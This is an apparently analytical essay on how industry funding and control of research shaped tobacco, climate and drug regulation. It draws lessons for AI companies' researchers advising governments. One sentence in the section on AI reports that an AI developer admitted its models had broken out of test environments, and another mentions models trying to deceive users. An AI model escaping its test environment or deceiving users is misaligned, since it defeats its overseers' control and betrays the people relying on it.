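Henry Rothschild, a researcher at Louisiana State University, shows how the lawyers' route worked. The Council turned him down for ordinary funding in 1981, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). Industry lawyers then paid for his work on genetic and environmental factors in lung cancer, and he later testified for the industry before Congress. Rothschild told the newspaper that nobody had restricted his findings and that "there was no quid pro quo". He may well have been right, because the lawyers could choose a scientist who already agreed with them. In 1978 he had co-written an article that called advice to eliminate cigarettes completely dubious.

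The ordinary grants could also go to research that did not address the harms of smoking. In 1994 the Council's chairman, James Glenn, told Congress that at most a tenth of its grants concerned smoking or tobacco. John Craighead, a pathologist who left the advisory board in 1977, later testified that he had resigned because the Council studied the basic causes of disease too much and tobacco too little. McAllister replied that Craighead's resignation letter had mentioned only other commitments, and that Craighead had later shown interest in rejoining. McAllister added that scientists had done the experiments with tobacco smoke decades earlier, some with Council money and some without.

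Three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Lisa Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that 70 per cent of its peer-reviewed projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A board of tobacco executives chose other projects without peer review, and almost two-thirds of those studied second-hand smoke.

### What the companies released

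Companies could also control which finished research became public. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a research laboratory in Germany and hired Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor, to coordinate it. Rylander sent its results to executives in the United States, who decided what to publish. Bero notes that they withheld studies suggesting that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The research was sound enough to worry Philip Morris, but health officials could not use it for years. A commission at the University of Geneva later concluded that Rylander had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry when he testified as an expert.

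In other cases the distortion was in the analysis itself. In 1981 a Japanese study by Takeshi Hirayama linked second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The tobacco industry argued that some of the wives he had counted as non-smokers were in fact smokers. To support this, its law firm Covington and Burling managed a new study in Japan, published in 1995 with an industry consultant as its only author. The article acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry", but readers could not tell from this that a law firm had run the project. E. Yano, one of the project's original Japanese investigators, had kept the data. He showed that the published analysis left some of it out, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

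Disclosure also failed in smaller ways. The Council told recipients of special project money to credit it in their articles, but McAllister conceded that some never did. Some ordinary grant recipients omitted the credit too, so carelessness explains part of the omissions.

### Who spoke to officials

Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, described one use of the special projects in a 1978 memo, writing that they were "designed to find scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses", either in court or before legislators. PBS's *Science to Order* confirms that the projects paid scientists who testified to Congress and state legislatures. When Californians voted on a smoking control measure in 1980, its opponents issued a paper that quoted several recipients of project money playing down second-hand smoke, without mentioning their ties to the industry.

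Six of the investigators funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research testified at government hearings, and all of their statements supported the tobacco industry's position. One of the Center's studies concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, but a congressional subcommittee found that the data had been altered and fabricated.

The industry did the same abroad. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* describes how tobacco companies paid consultants through Covington and Burling and encouraged them to seek research work from government bodies to look more credible. The review lists a director in the Philippine health ministry among the researchers the industry funded.

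Officials also invited the tobacco industry to take part. The National Cancer Institute asked tobacco companies to join its Tobacco Working Group, which was planning a less hazardous cigarette. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* explains that the institute assumed the companies wanted safer cigarettes and knew things about the product that it did not. Decades later, an expert committee advising the Food and Drug Administration asked the companies for information because it wanted to hear from everyone concerned. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, the companies sent legal and regulatory staff with carefully prepared messages and were satisfied with the committee's report. The staff did not hide their affiliations, but the committee still heard only what the companies had chosen to tell it.

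When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed second-hand smoke in 1992, it revised its report in response to valid criticisms from the tobacco industry. Bero thinks the volume of industry comments probably also delayed the report, which is close to what Wagner calls information capture.

### *United States v. Philip Morris*

The US government sued the main cigarette makers in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury and ruled in August 2006 that the companies had defrauded consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. One manufacturer, Liggett, was not held liable, as California Healthline reported in *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. An appeals court upheld her findings in part, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

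Judge Kessler held that over about fifty years various defendants had suppressed, concealed and terminated research, and had destroyed documents, partly to avoid regulation (reprinted in the blog Blackstone Today, 2009). She especially criticized the lawyers, writing that they paid witnesses enormous fees and "often hid the relationship between those witnesses and the industry" (quoted in Discover, *Seven Days to Go*). Her order made the companies publish corrective statements and keep their internal documents public for another 15 years (Tobacco Control Laws, *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.).

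Kessler's ruling is much better evidence than a leaked memo, because both sides could call witnesses and challenge documents. But she ruled on fraud against consumers. A finding that companies misled the public to avoid regulation shows intent. It doesn't show how far they changed the rules, which anyone alleging capture would also have to establish.

### Exxon's warming projections

Exxon employed its own climate scientists from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked how well those scientists had forecast the warming that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers for temperature projections that also stated or implied future carbon dioxide levels in the air. They found 16 projections, in seven internal memos and five published papers from between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists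 had modelled 12 of the projections, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from outside work.

The study compared each projection with observed temperatures from the projection's publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. It also compared projected and observed warming for a given increase in trapped heat, because a forecast can miss if its modellers understood the climate well but guessed emissions wrongly. A projection passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between forecast and observation included zero.

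Of the 16 projections, 10 passed on the plain warming rate and 12 on the adjusted measure. Some documents gave high, low and central versions of one forecast, and counting each set once gives 10 out of 12 on the plain rate and 9 out of 12 on the adjusted measure. The study's headline range of 63 to 83 per cent comes from these counts. The company's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections.

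The study also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one no better than the no-warming forecast scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent and the independent ones 69 per cent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent on the warming rate. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, scored poorly because it predicted too much warming.

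Exxon's public statements were very different from its scientists' projections. A 1988 company memo set out a public affairs strategy of emphasising "the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet support reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. Exxon's own 1982 projection had put the difference in warming at 1.3°C. Its scientists had typically estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, and in 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced that it had detected a human effect.

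The same thing happened to industry scientists in the Global Climate Coalition, a lobbying group of oil, coal, car and other companies that opposed limits on emissions. Its technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basic science of greenhouse warming could not be denied, and they rebutted sceptics' theories. The New York Times reported in 2009, based on papers filed in a lawsuit, that the coalition had dropped the rebuttal.

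An official who spoke to Exxon's climate modellers in the 1980s would therefore have heard roughly what university scientists believed, but one who relied on the chief executive in 2000 would have got the opposite impression. The researchers were right, but the channel between them and the government distorted their findings. An official needs to know whether a company scientist is honest and competent, and also who chose that scientist to speak, who cleared the briefing and which results were left out.

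### ExxonMobil's reply and the study's weak points

ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman said in 2023 that people who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and the company has pointed to a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge found no proof that it had misled investors. That case was about how the company accounted for the cost of future climate rules, so it has little bearing on the accuracy of the projections. An ExxonMobil executive also disputed a 2017 study by Supran and Oreskes, partly because it compared Exxon's research with advertisements by Mobil, a separate company until the two merged in 1999. This criticism applies less to the 2023 study, because most of the statements it quotes date from after the merger.

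Two of the three researchers behind the 2023 *Science* study of Exxon's climate projections had given expert help in climate lawsuits, and Oreskes had been a paid consultant to a law firm that sued ExxonMobil. They declared this. Supran's language was not neutral either. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), he called the results "the nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's defence. But the data and code are public, so critics can check the calculations. The comparison with the company's public statements is weaker, because the team searched systematically for projections but illustrated the denials with chosen quotations.

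The study also shows less secrecy than the slogan "Exxon Knew" suggests. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and academic and government scientists knew just as much, so officials did not need Exxon to tell them about global warming. The company held back its agreement with outside scientists' findings, which would have carried weight because it came from an oil company.

### What survives in an archive

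Bero points out that industry examples may dominate the record partly because lawsuits forced asbestos and tobacco companies to hand over their letters. Most industries have no comparable archive. If a company's scientists briefed a ministry accurately and the ministry wrote a sensible rule, nobody sued, so the files stayed closed. Historians also chose to study tobacco and oil because those stories ended badly. The archives can therefore show how distortion works, but not how often it happens.

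The tobacco archive has gaps too. The court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven senior executives had broken an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. Involving lawyers in research also helped the companies keep results out of court by claiming legal privilege.

Hindsight also distorts how we read the archives. An Exxon manager reading the 1982 projection could not know that it would score 82 per cent, and had the much less accurate 1977 projection to compare it with. Memos can mislead too, because a lawyer like Pepples recorded what he hoped to get from scientists, which may not be what they gave him.

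### Does the comparison fit AI?

Several writers think this history applies to AI. Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compared technology companies' funding of academic AI research with tobacco companies' funding of medical research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns of a "deny and delay" playbook, in which industries demand more evidence until regulation comes too late. It adds that five of the 17 people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article should have disclosed these ties, but a prominent job is much easier to discover than a payment through a law firm.

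The stronger parallel is that companies control which findings are released. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies restrict access to data and employ large research teams with no obligation to share their work. A safety researcher whose employer decides which test results to release is in much the same position as the staff of Philip Morris's German laboratory, however good the research.

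Tobacco and oil executives publicly played down the harm, whereas in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But tobacco companies also called the suspicion about smoking "a matter of deep concern to us" in their "Frank Statement", so a company's expressions of general concern are a poor guide to how it will treat its own bad results. Anthropic's admission that its models had broken out of test environments is better evidence of candour because it was specific and embarrassing, but it doesn't show what Anthropic or its rivals have chosen not to report.

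Outsiders could also check the harms of tobacco and oil without the companies' help. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers without a cigarette company's permission, and climate scientists could measure temperatures themselves. Governments could therefore keep the tobacco industry at a distance without losing essential evidence, as a World Health Organization treaty now requires. But outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access. Officials would lose evidence that no university could replace if they shut out company researchers, but relying on those researchers makes it harder to notice what is missing.

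The science on AI is closer to 1954 than to 2000. Experts disagree about the risks, so a company that stresses uncertainty may be reporting it accurately. Judge Kessler could tell whether the tobacco companies' doubts before 1964 were honest because she could compare their private and public statements. Officials could make the same comparison for a frontier developer, without waiting for a lawsuit, if they could read its internal risk assessments alongside its briefings.

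## Whether industry ties change findings and votes

Company archives cannot show how often findings favor the funder, so researchers sort large sets of articles, trials or votes by whether the people behind them had ties to a company, then compare the results. Most of this work concerns medicine, where trial reports usually disclose their funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports hundreds of such comparisons published since the mid-1990s. Researchers have repeatedly found that industry-funded studies reach conclusions that suit the funder more often than other studies do, a pattern they call the funding effect.

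### Reviews of passive smoking

The most lopsided result comes from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors rated each article's quality without knowing who wrote it or what the study was testing. An author counted as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have taken its money or joined activities it sponsored.

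Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and affiliated authors had written 29 of the 39. Barnes and Bero tested whether an article's quality, peer review, topic, year or author affiliation predicted that conclusion with the others held constant. Only affiliation did, with an odds ratio of 88.4. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean "88 times as likely". If 10 in 100 unaffiliated reviews found no harm, an odds ratio of 88 would imply that about 91 in 100 affiliated ones did. The estimate is imprecise because the sample is small, but even the bottom of its 95 per cent confidence interval, 16.4, would imply about 65 in 100.

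So an official who threw out the badly written reviews would not have removed the industry's influence. But some affiliated scientists may have doubted the danger before the industry approached them, since a scientist whom the industry invited to a symposium counted as affiliated. Including such scientists would have widened the gap between the affiliated and unaffiliated groups, while secret payments would have narrowed it by putting some of the industry's authors in the unaffiliated group.

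*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a later comparison of reviews on artificial sweeteners and weight, found a similar pattern in a much smaller sample. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, against one of the 23 without industry funding. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so quality again did not distinguish them. But with only four industry reviews, one fewer favourable result among them would have cut the ratio of the two groups' rates from about 17 to about 11.

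### Trials of drugs and devices

The broadest data come from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in 100 other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 and 67 in 100 industry-sponsored studies would be.

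The reviewers also checked whether the industry's studies were worse. They used standard criteria for risk of bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments and kept track of everyone who dropped out. The industry's studies did not differ from the others on most of these criteria, and they were more often satisfactory on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

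Such checks assess whether a trial answered its question fairly, but the sponsor has usually chosen the question. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* examined 157 trials published in three leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020. Those with industry funding were more likely to compare the new drug with a placebo or no treatment. Even a well-run trial of that kind can show that a drug works but not whether it is better than drugs already in use.

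Sponsors can also choose the dose. When trials gave the two drugs at unequal doses, the drug under study usually had the higher one, according to research summarised in *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research*. Sponsors can pick an outcome that is likely to reach statistical significance but matters less to patients. After the trial, they can leave a bad result unpublished, which a check of published papers cannot detect, or publish a good one several times. Both practices lead later reviews of the literature to overestimate the benefit.

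A developer testing an AI model makes similar choices. It can report that a new model tries to deceive users less often than its predecessor. If a rival's model does so even less often, this is like showing that a drug beats a placebo when a better drug exists. An outside reviewer could rerun the test and confirm every number without realizing that the comparison was the wrong one.

In six papers covered by the Cochrane review, the written conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). Officials therefore have more reason to doubt a sponsored study's summary than its data. Lundh and colleagues describe findings on harms, which are what officials most want to know about in AI, as similar in the two groups. But only four papers covered harms, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to rule out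 a large difference in either direction.

### Do companies just pick winners?

Industry trials may succeed more often because the drugs are better. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2013) argued in *Treatment Success in Cancer* that companies put a treatment into a large trial only after long research has made success likely. If so, the higher success rate is real, and readers would be wrong to discount it.

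Trials that compare two drugs directly can help test whether funding affects findings. If two rival companies each fund a trial comparing their drugs, and each finds its own drug better, the results cannot both reflect which drug is better. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, studied 192 trials that compared a statin, a type of cholesterol drug, with another drug, and found that the results tended to favour the sponsor's product. Sponsors' choice of which drugs to test cannot fully explain this, but their choice of doses or of which results to publish could.

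Other evidence is harder to interpret. *Randomised trials in context* describes an analysis of 546 registered trials in which 85 per cent of those with an industry sponsor had a favourable outcome, compared with 50 per cent of those with a government sponsor. Among trials with a non-profit sponsor, 85 per cent had a favourable outcome where industry had contributed and 62 per cent where it had not. Either the contribution changed the trials or companies contributed to the promising ones. Among the most-cited trials of 2019 to 2022, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favourable results in 279 of 303 funded by industry alone (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80 per cent). The odds ratio is 2.9, which can make the gap between those percentages sound much larger than it is.

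Not every study finds the effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of the benefit in cardiovascular trials, but industry had funded 88 per cent of them, leaving few other trials for comparison.

### How FDA advisers vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on some new drugs but does not have to follow it. Members vote in public and the agency discloses many of their financial ties, so researchers can compare the two. The committees' work resembles policy advice more than a drug trial does, because members judge evidence that others produced.

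In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 per cent of them, at least one voting adviser had disclosed a conflict of interest. Removing the votes of everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome at any of the 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no vote on a particular drug.

Without the conflicted advisers, the margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because many of the panels were unanimous. A panel that votes 12 to 0 for a drug and then loses three members votes 9 to 0, whether or not ties influenced those three. A fairer test compares members of the same panel, and there the conflicted advisers were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug. Lurie and colleagues overstated this result when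 they took it to mean that each conflicted person made the whole meeting 10 per cent more likely to favour the drug. The ratio describes individual votes, and they had found no link between a panel's share of conflicted members and its decision. The researchers worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure, so advocacy groups can overstate results as well as drug companies.

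Advisers with ties to the drug's competitors showed bias in its favour, but those with ties to its own maker did not. Lurie and colleagues offered several explanations: only 11 meetings were usable for analysing ties to the maker, the FDA may have screened out the worst conflicts of that kind, and any tie may indicate a generally friendly attitude to industry.

Their finding that no outcome would have changed also has exceptions outside their sample, because even a modest lean can change the result when a vote is close. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in favour of the drugs, while the other advisers cast 56 per cent. Without the advisers who had taken fees, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* reports that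 one of six decisions by a cancer panel would have gone the other way without its conflicted members.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. That was enough to separate members tied only to the drug's maker (the sponsor) from those who also had ties to its competitors. In the table, 1 means no difference from members without ties. The two columns use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable.

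| Adviser's tie | Lurie and colleagues: ratio of chances of voting for the drug | Pham-Kanter: ratio of odds of voting for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.74 (could be chance) | see the next three rows |
| Sponsor only | not separated | 1.49 |
| Sponsor and competitors | not separated | 1.16 (could be chance) |
| Sponsor only, on its advisory board | not separated | 4.97 |
| Competitor | 1.20 | no detectable bias |

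If an adviser were otherwise equally likely to vote yes or no, an odds ratio of 1.49 would raise the chance of a yes from 50 to about 60 per cent, and one of 4.97 would raise it to about 83. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) explains that Pham-Kanter also found more favourable votes among advisers who owned part of the sponsor or gave paid talks for it alone. Advisers who had taken honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were *less* likely to support the drug than members without ties.

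At a later conference, she said that sitting on the sponsor's board or holding a stake in the sponsor raised the figure from 50 to 85 per cent, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. She also said that a tie in itself was nothing to be outraged about, because the kind of tie mattered so much.

### What this implies for a researcher with shares in one company

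A safety researcher who holds shares in their employer, and none in its rivals, has the kind of tie that was associated with biased votes in Pham-Kanter's study. They also depend more on the company than most of the advisers in that study, who typically had a main job elsewhere. Selling the shares would remove one financial interest, but the researcher would still draw a salary from the company.

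It is unclear why ties to competitors made a difference. One plausible reason is that a drug's approval is good for its maker and bad for the firms selling rival drugs, so an adviser with ties to both has conflicting interests. A researcher with shares in several AI companies would have similar conflicts on a question that divides those companies, such as whether one developer may release a particular model. But if a law that made every frontier developer pay for outside testing lowered the value of one AI company, it would probably lower the others too. A researcher with shares in all of them would then have as much reason to oppose the law as one with shares in a single company.

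The amount of money at stake may matter less than one would expect. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on companies' share prices, so a member who owned shares usually had little to gain from the vote. Members with a stake still leaned towards the sponsor, which suggests that loyalty, familiarity or prior opinion partly explain their votes. An AI researcher may stand to gain or lose much more money from a law, which would add a financial motive.

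The comparison has a serious gap because Lurie and colleagues left company employees out of their analysis, and company employees do not vote on these committees. The closest match to a company researcher at a hearing is someone who speaks in the public session. In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' ties affected their votes. But speakers with financial ties were consistently more likely to favour the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory* found that 43 per cent of speakers reported a conflict, across 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023.

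Who comes to speak probably explains much of those ratios. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting, and a drug company has no reason to fly in a patient its drug failed to help. An AI company has the same power to select speakers when it decides which of its researchers will testify.

### Expertise as a confounder

Companies want advice from the best scientists, so advisers with ties may know more. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that FDA advisers with industry ties published more and won more government grants. They built a statistical model of voting to separate each adviser's skill from the bias linked to their ties. In the model, advisers with ties were more skilled and more likely to vote for drugs, but removing the ties changed the chance of a favourable vote only slightly.

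*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found that after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest from FDA committees, members' average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval rose. If conflicted members had been pushing drugs through, approval votes should have fallen. The drugs under review may also have changed, however, so the exclusions may not have caused the rise. The same study found that ties were weakly linked to votes for approval on the FDA's own narrow measure of conflict, but significantly linked to votes against approval on a broader measure. An earlier version, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, reported that associations with advocacy groups also predicted how members voted.

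Excluding experts with conflicts of interest could do more harm in AI than in medicine, because a cardiologist is easier to replace than someone who has studied an unreleased model.

### Evidence in comments on tobacco rules

Officials also receive evidence in writing, where each side chooses what to cite. In 2014 the FDA proposed regulating electronic cigarettes and asked for comments on possible limits on flavoured ones. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, compared the evidence in key comments for and against regulating flavours. The comments against regulation leaned more heavily on evidence that had conflicts of interest and lacked peer review.

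This compares sides, and people without industry money can oppose a rule. Electronic cigarettes had been on the American market only since 2007, so people who believed that flavours helped smokers quit may have had few peer-reviewed studies to cite. Peer review is also not a reliable filter, since it did not predict the conclusions of the passive smoking reviews once Barnes and Bero accounted for affiliation.

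In a similar consultation in New Zealand, the split between industry and health organisations was less clear. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* looked at how organisations used the most frequently cited sources on flavours. Both industry organisations that cited these sources argued that flavours help people to stop smoking. Two health organisations argued the same, while the other 11 stressed the appeal of flavours to young people and non-smokers.

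Selective citation doesn't require a commercial motive either. Tran and colleagues point to research that found only 5 per cent of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both political sides. An official who checks only the industry's references for cherry-picking will miss it elsewhere. Funding is still worth checking, because a reader can often find out who paid for a study much faster than they can judge whether it is right.

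### Whether money changes views or finds people who already hold them

Suppose 20 doctors have studied a drug and 10 think it works. The company invites five of those 10 to join its advisory board. If all 20 then vote, every doctor with a tie to the company will support the drug, compared with a third of the others, even though nobody has changed their mind. Money that did change minds could produce an equally large gap. Pham-Kanter's data cannot distinguish the two cases, and her largest effect was for advisory boards, whose members the company picks.

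Statistical controls help only with what researchers can measure. Barnes and Bero could control for an article's quality, but not for what its author believed before any contact with the industry. Better evidence would come from following the same experts before and after they acquire a tie, or from companies assigning consulting work at random, which they have no reason to do. The evidence on FDA advisers leans somewhat towards selection, because removing the ties changes little in Kyle and Camara's model. The statin trials lean the other way, because their results were associated with who sponsored them, even though each trial compared one drug directly with another.

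Both explanations predict the same lopsided advice, but they call for different remedies. If pay changes researchers' views, it helps to limit their shareholdings or to keep people with a stake out of the decision. If companies find people who already agree with them, the advice will be just as lopsided after a researcher sells every share, so an official would do better to choose the speaker than to accept the one the company sends.

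Letting officials choose which AI company researchers to hear from doesn't remove all of the selection, because some of it happens when people join or leave the company. People who think nobody should build more capable models seldom apply to a company that builds them, and some employees who come to think so resign. Those who remain may be entirely sincere, but an official who interviewed all of them would still not hear from the people who left or never applied.

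## Experiments and surveys on disclosure, advocacy and trust

Drug companies choose their consultants, so advisers' voting records cannot settle whether the money changed their minds. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning some volunteers a small financial conflict of interest. Apart from chance, any difference between their advice and that of the other volunteers then comes from the money. Random assignment can also show what happens when advisers disclose a conflict, and how much trust scientists lose by arguing for a policy.

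### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked 147 Carnegie Mellon University students to act as either estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, and saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full procedure.

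Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, and 50 cents less for every further 50 cents of error. The experimenters paid one group of advisers on the same scale, so those advisers also wanted an accurate guess. They paid the other advisers more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. If a jar held $15.58, a guess of $16 would earn the estimator $5 and the conflicted adviser nothing, while a guess of $21 would earn the estimator nothing and the adviser $5.50.

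Some estimators with a conflicted adviser saw a note in large bold type, just below the adviser's suggestion, saying that the adviser earned more when the estimate was high. The others were not told this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
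| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between guess and suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When the conflict of interest was disclosed to estimators, advisers inflated their suggestions more than twice as much. Estimators became warier, but not by enough. The average suggestion rose by $4.00, while the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, and even that increase could have been due to chance. Estimators' guesses also became more scattered, so their errors grew even though the average guess was almost exactly right. Estimators earned less with disclosure and advisers earned more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

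The advisers also estimated each jar's value privately and earned money for accurate estimates. Conflicted advisers' private estimates were more than a dollar higher than those of advisers paid for accuracy. This difference may also be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if people partly come to believe their own exaggerated advice.

The experiment had a flaw. Advisers paid for accuracy tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who marked it down could end up further away. The team therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had photographs, maps and details of each house, kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and read disclosures that the advisers had copied out by hand. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average.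 Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 when the estimator did not know of the conflict and $255,000 when the estimator did. This time disclosure made estimators mark the advice down significantly, which tended to improve their guesses, but disclosure's effects on pay were similar to those in the first experiment.

### Why listeners and advisers respond badly

Listeners adjust too little partly because people struggle to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. They warned some students that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The suggested figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. Listeners also tend to trust the adviser they know.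 Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that gifts might influence doctors in general, but few could imagine gifts influencing their own doctor. An official who has worked with the same company researcher for years may well make the same exception for that researcher.

Advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the discount they expect listeners to apply, as the researcher does in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also exaggerate because they feel that a listener who has been warned is responsible for the outcome, which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore call moral licensing. Their 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both mechanisms and found that each can make advice more biased. A company researcher who opens a briefing by declaring shares in the company might then describe its safety record more generously than they otherwise would, without meaning to deceive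 anyone.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest could trust the advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. This effect is probably weaker for a senator than for a patient, since few senators feel obliged to help a lobbyist earn more. It may be stronger for a junior aide who depends on the researcher for information and wants to stay on good terms.

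### When disclosure works better

The coin-jar advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments, using real money, on what advisers do when they can. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict*, some advisers could choose between pay that rewarded them only if the client also benefited and more lucrative pay that came at the client's expense. Most took the lucrative option when there was no disclosure, but far fewer did when they knew the client would be told.

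A safety researcher employed by a frontier developer has an unavoidable conflict of interest, the salary, but can often avoid others, such as a paid seat on another AI company's advisory board. The company can also limit conflicts by sending a researcher who owns fewer shares. On this evidence, a disclosure rule may do more good before the briefing, when researchers decide which interests to take on and companies decide whom to send, than during it.

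Sah (2019), *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias among advisers who thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it among those who thought the norm was to look after themselves. The norm is unclear for company researchers, since an employee speaking to a government might see either the public or the employer as the client.

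Reputation is a less certain safeguard. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had a reputation to protect. Concern for reputation reduced biased advice only when there was no disclosure. If that holds more widely, researchers who have declared an interest may feel that this has already protected their reputation.

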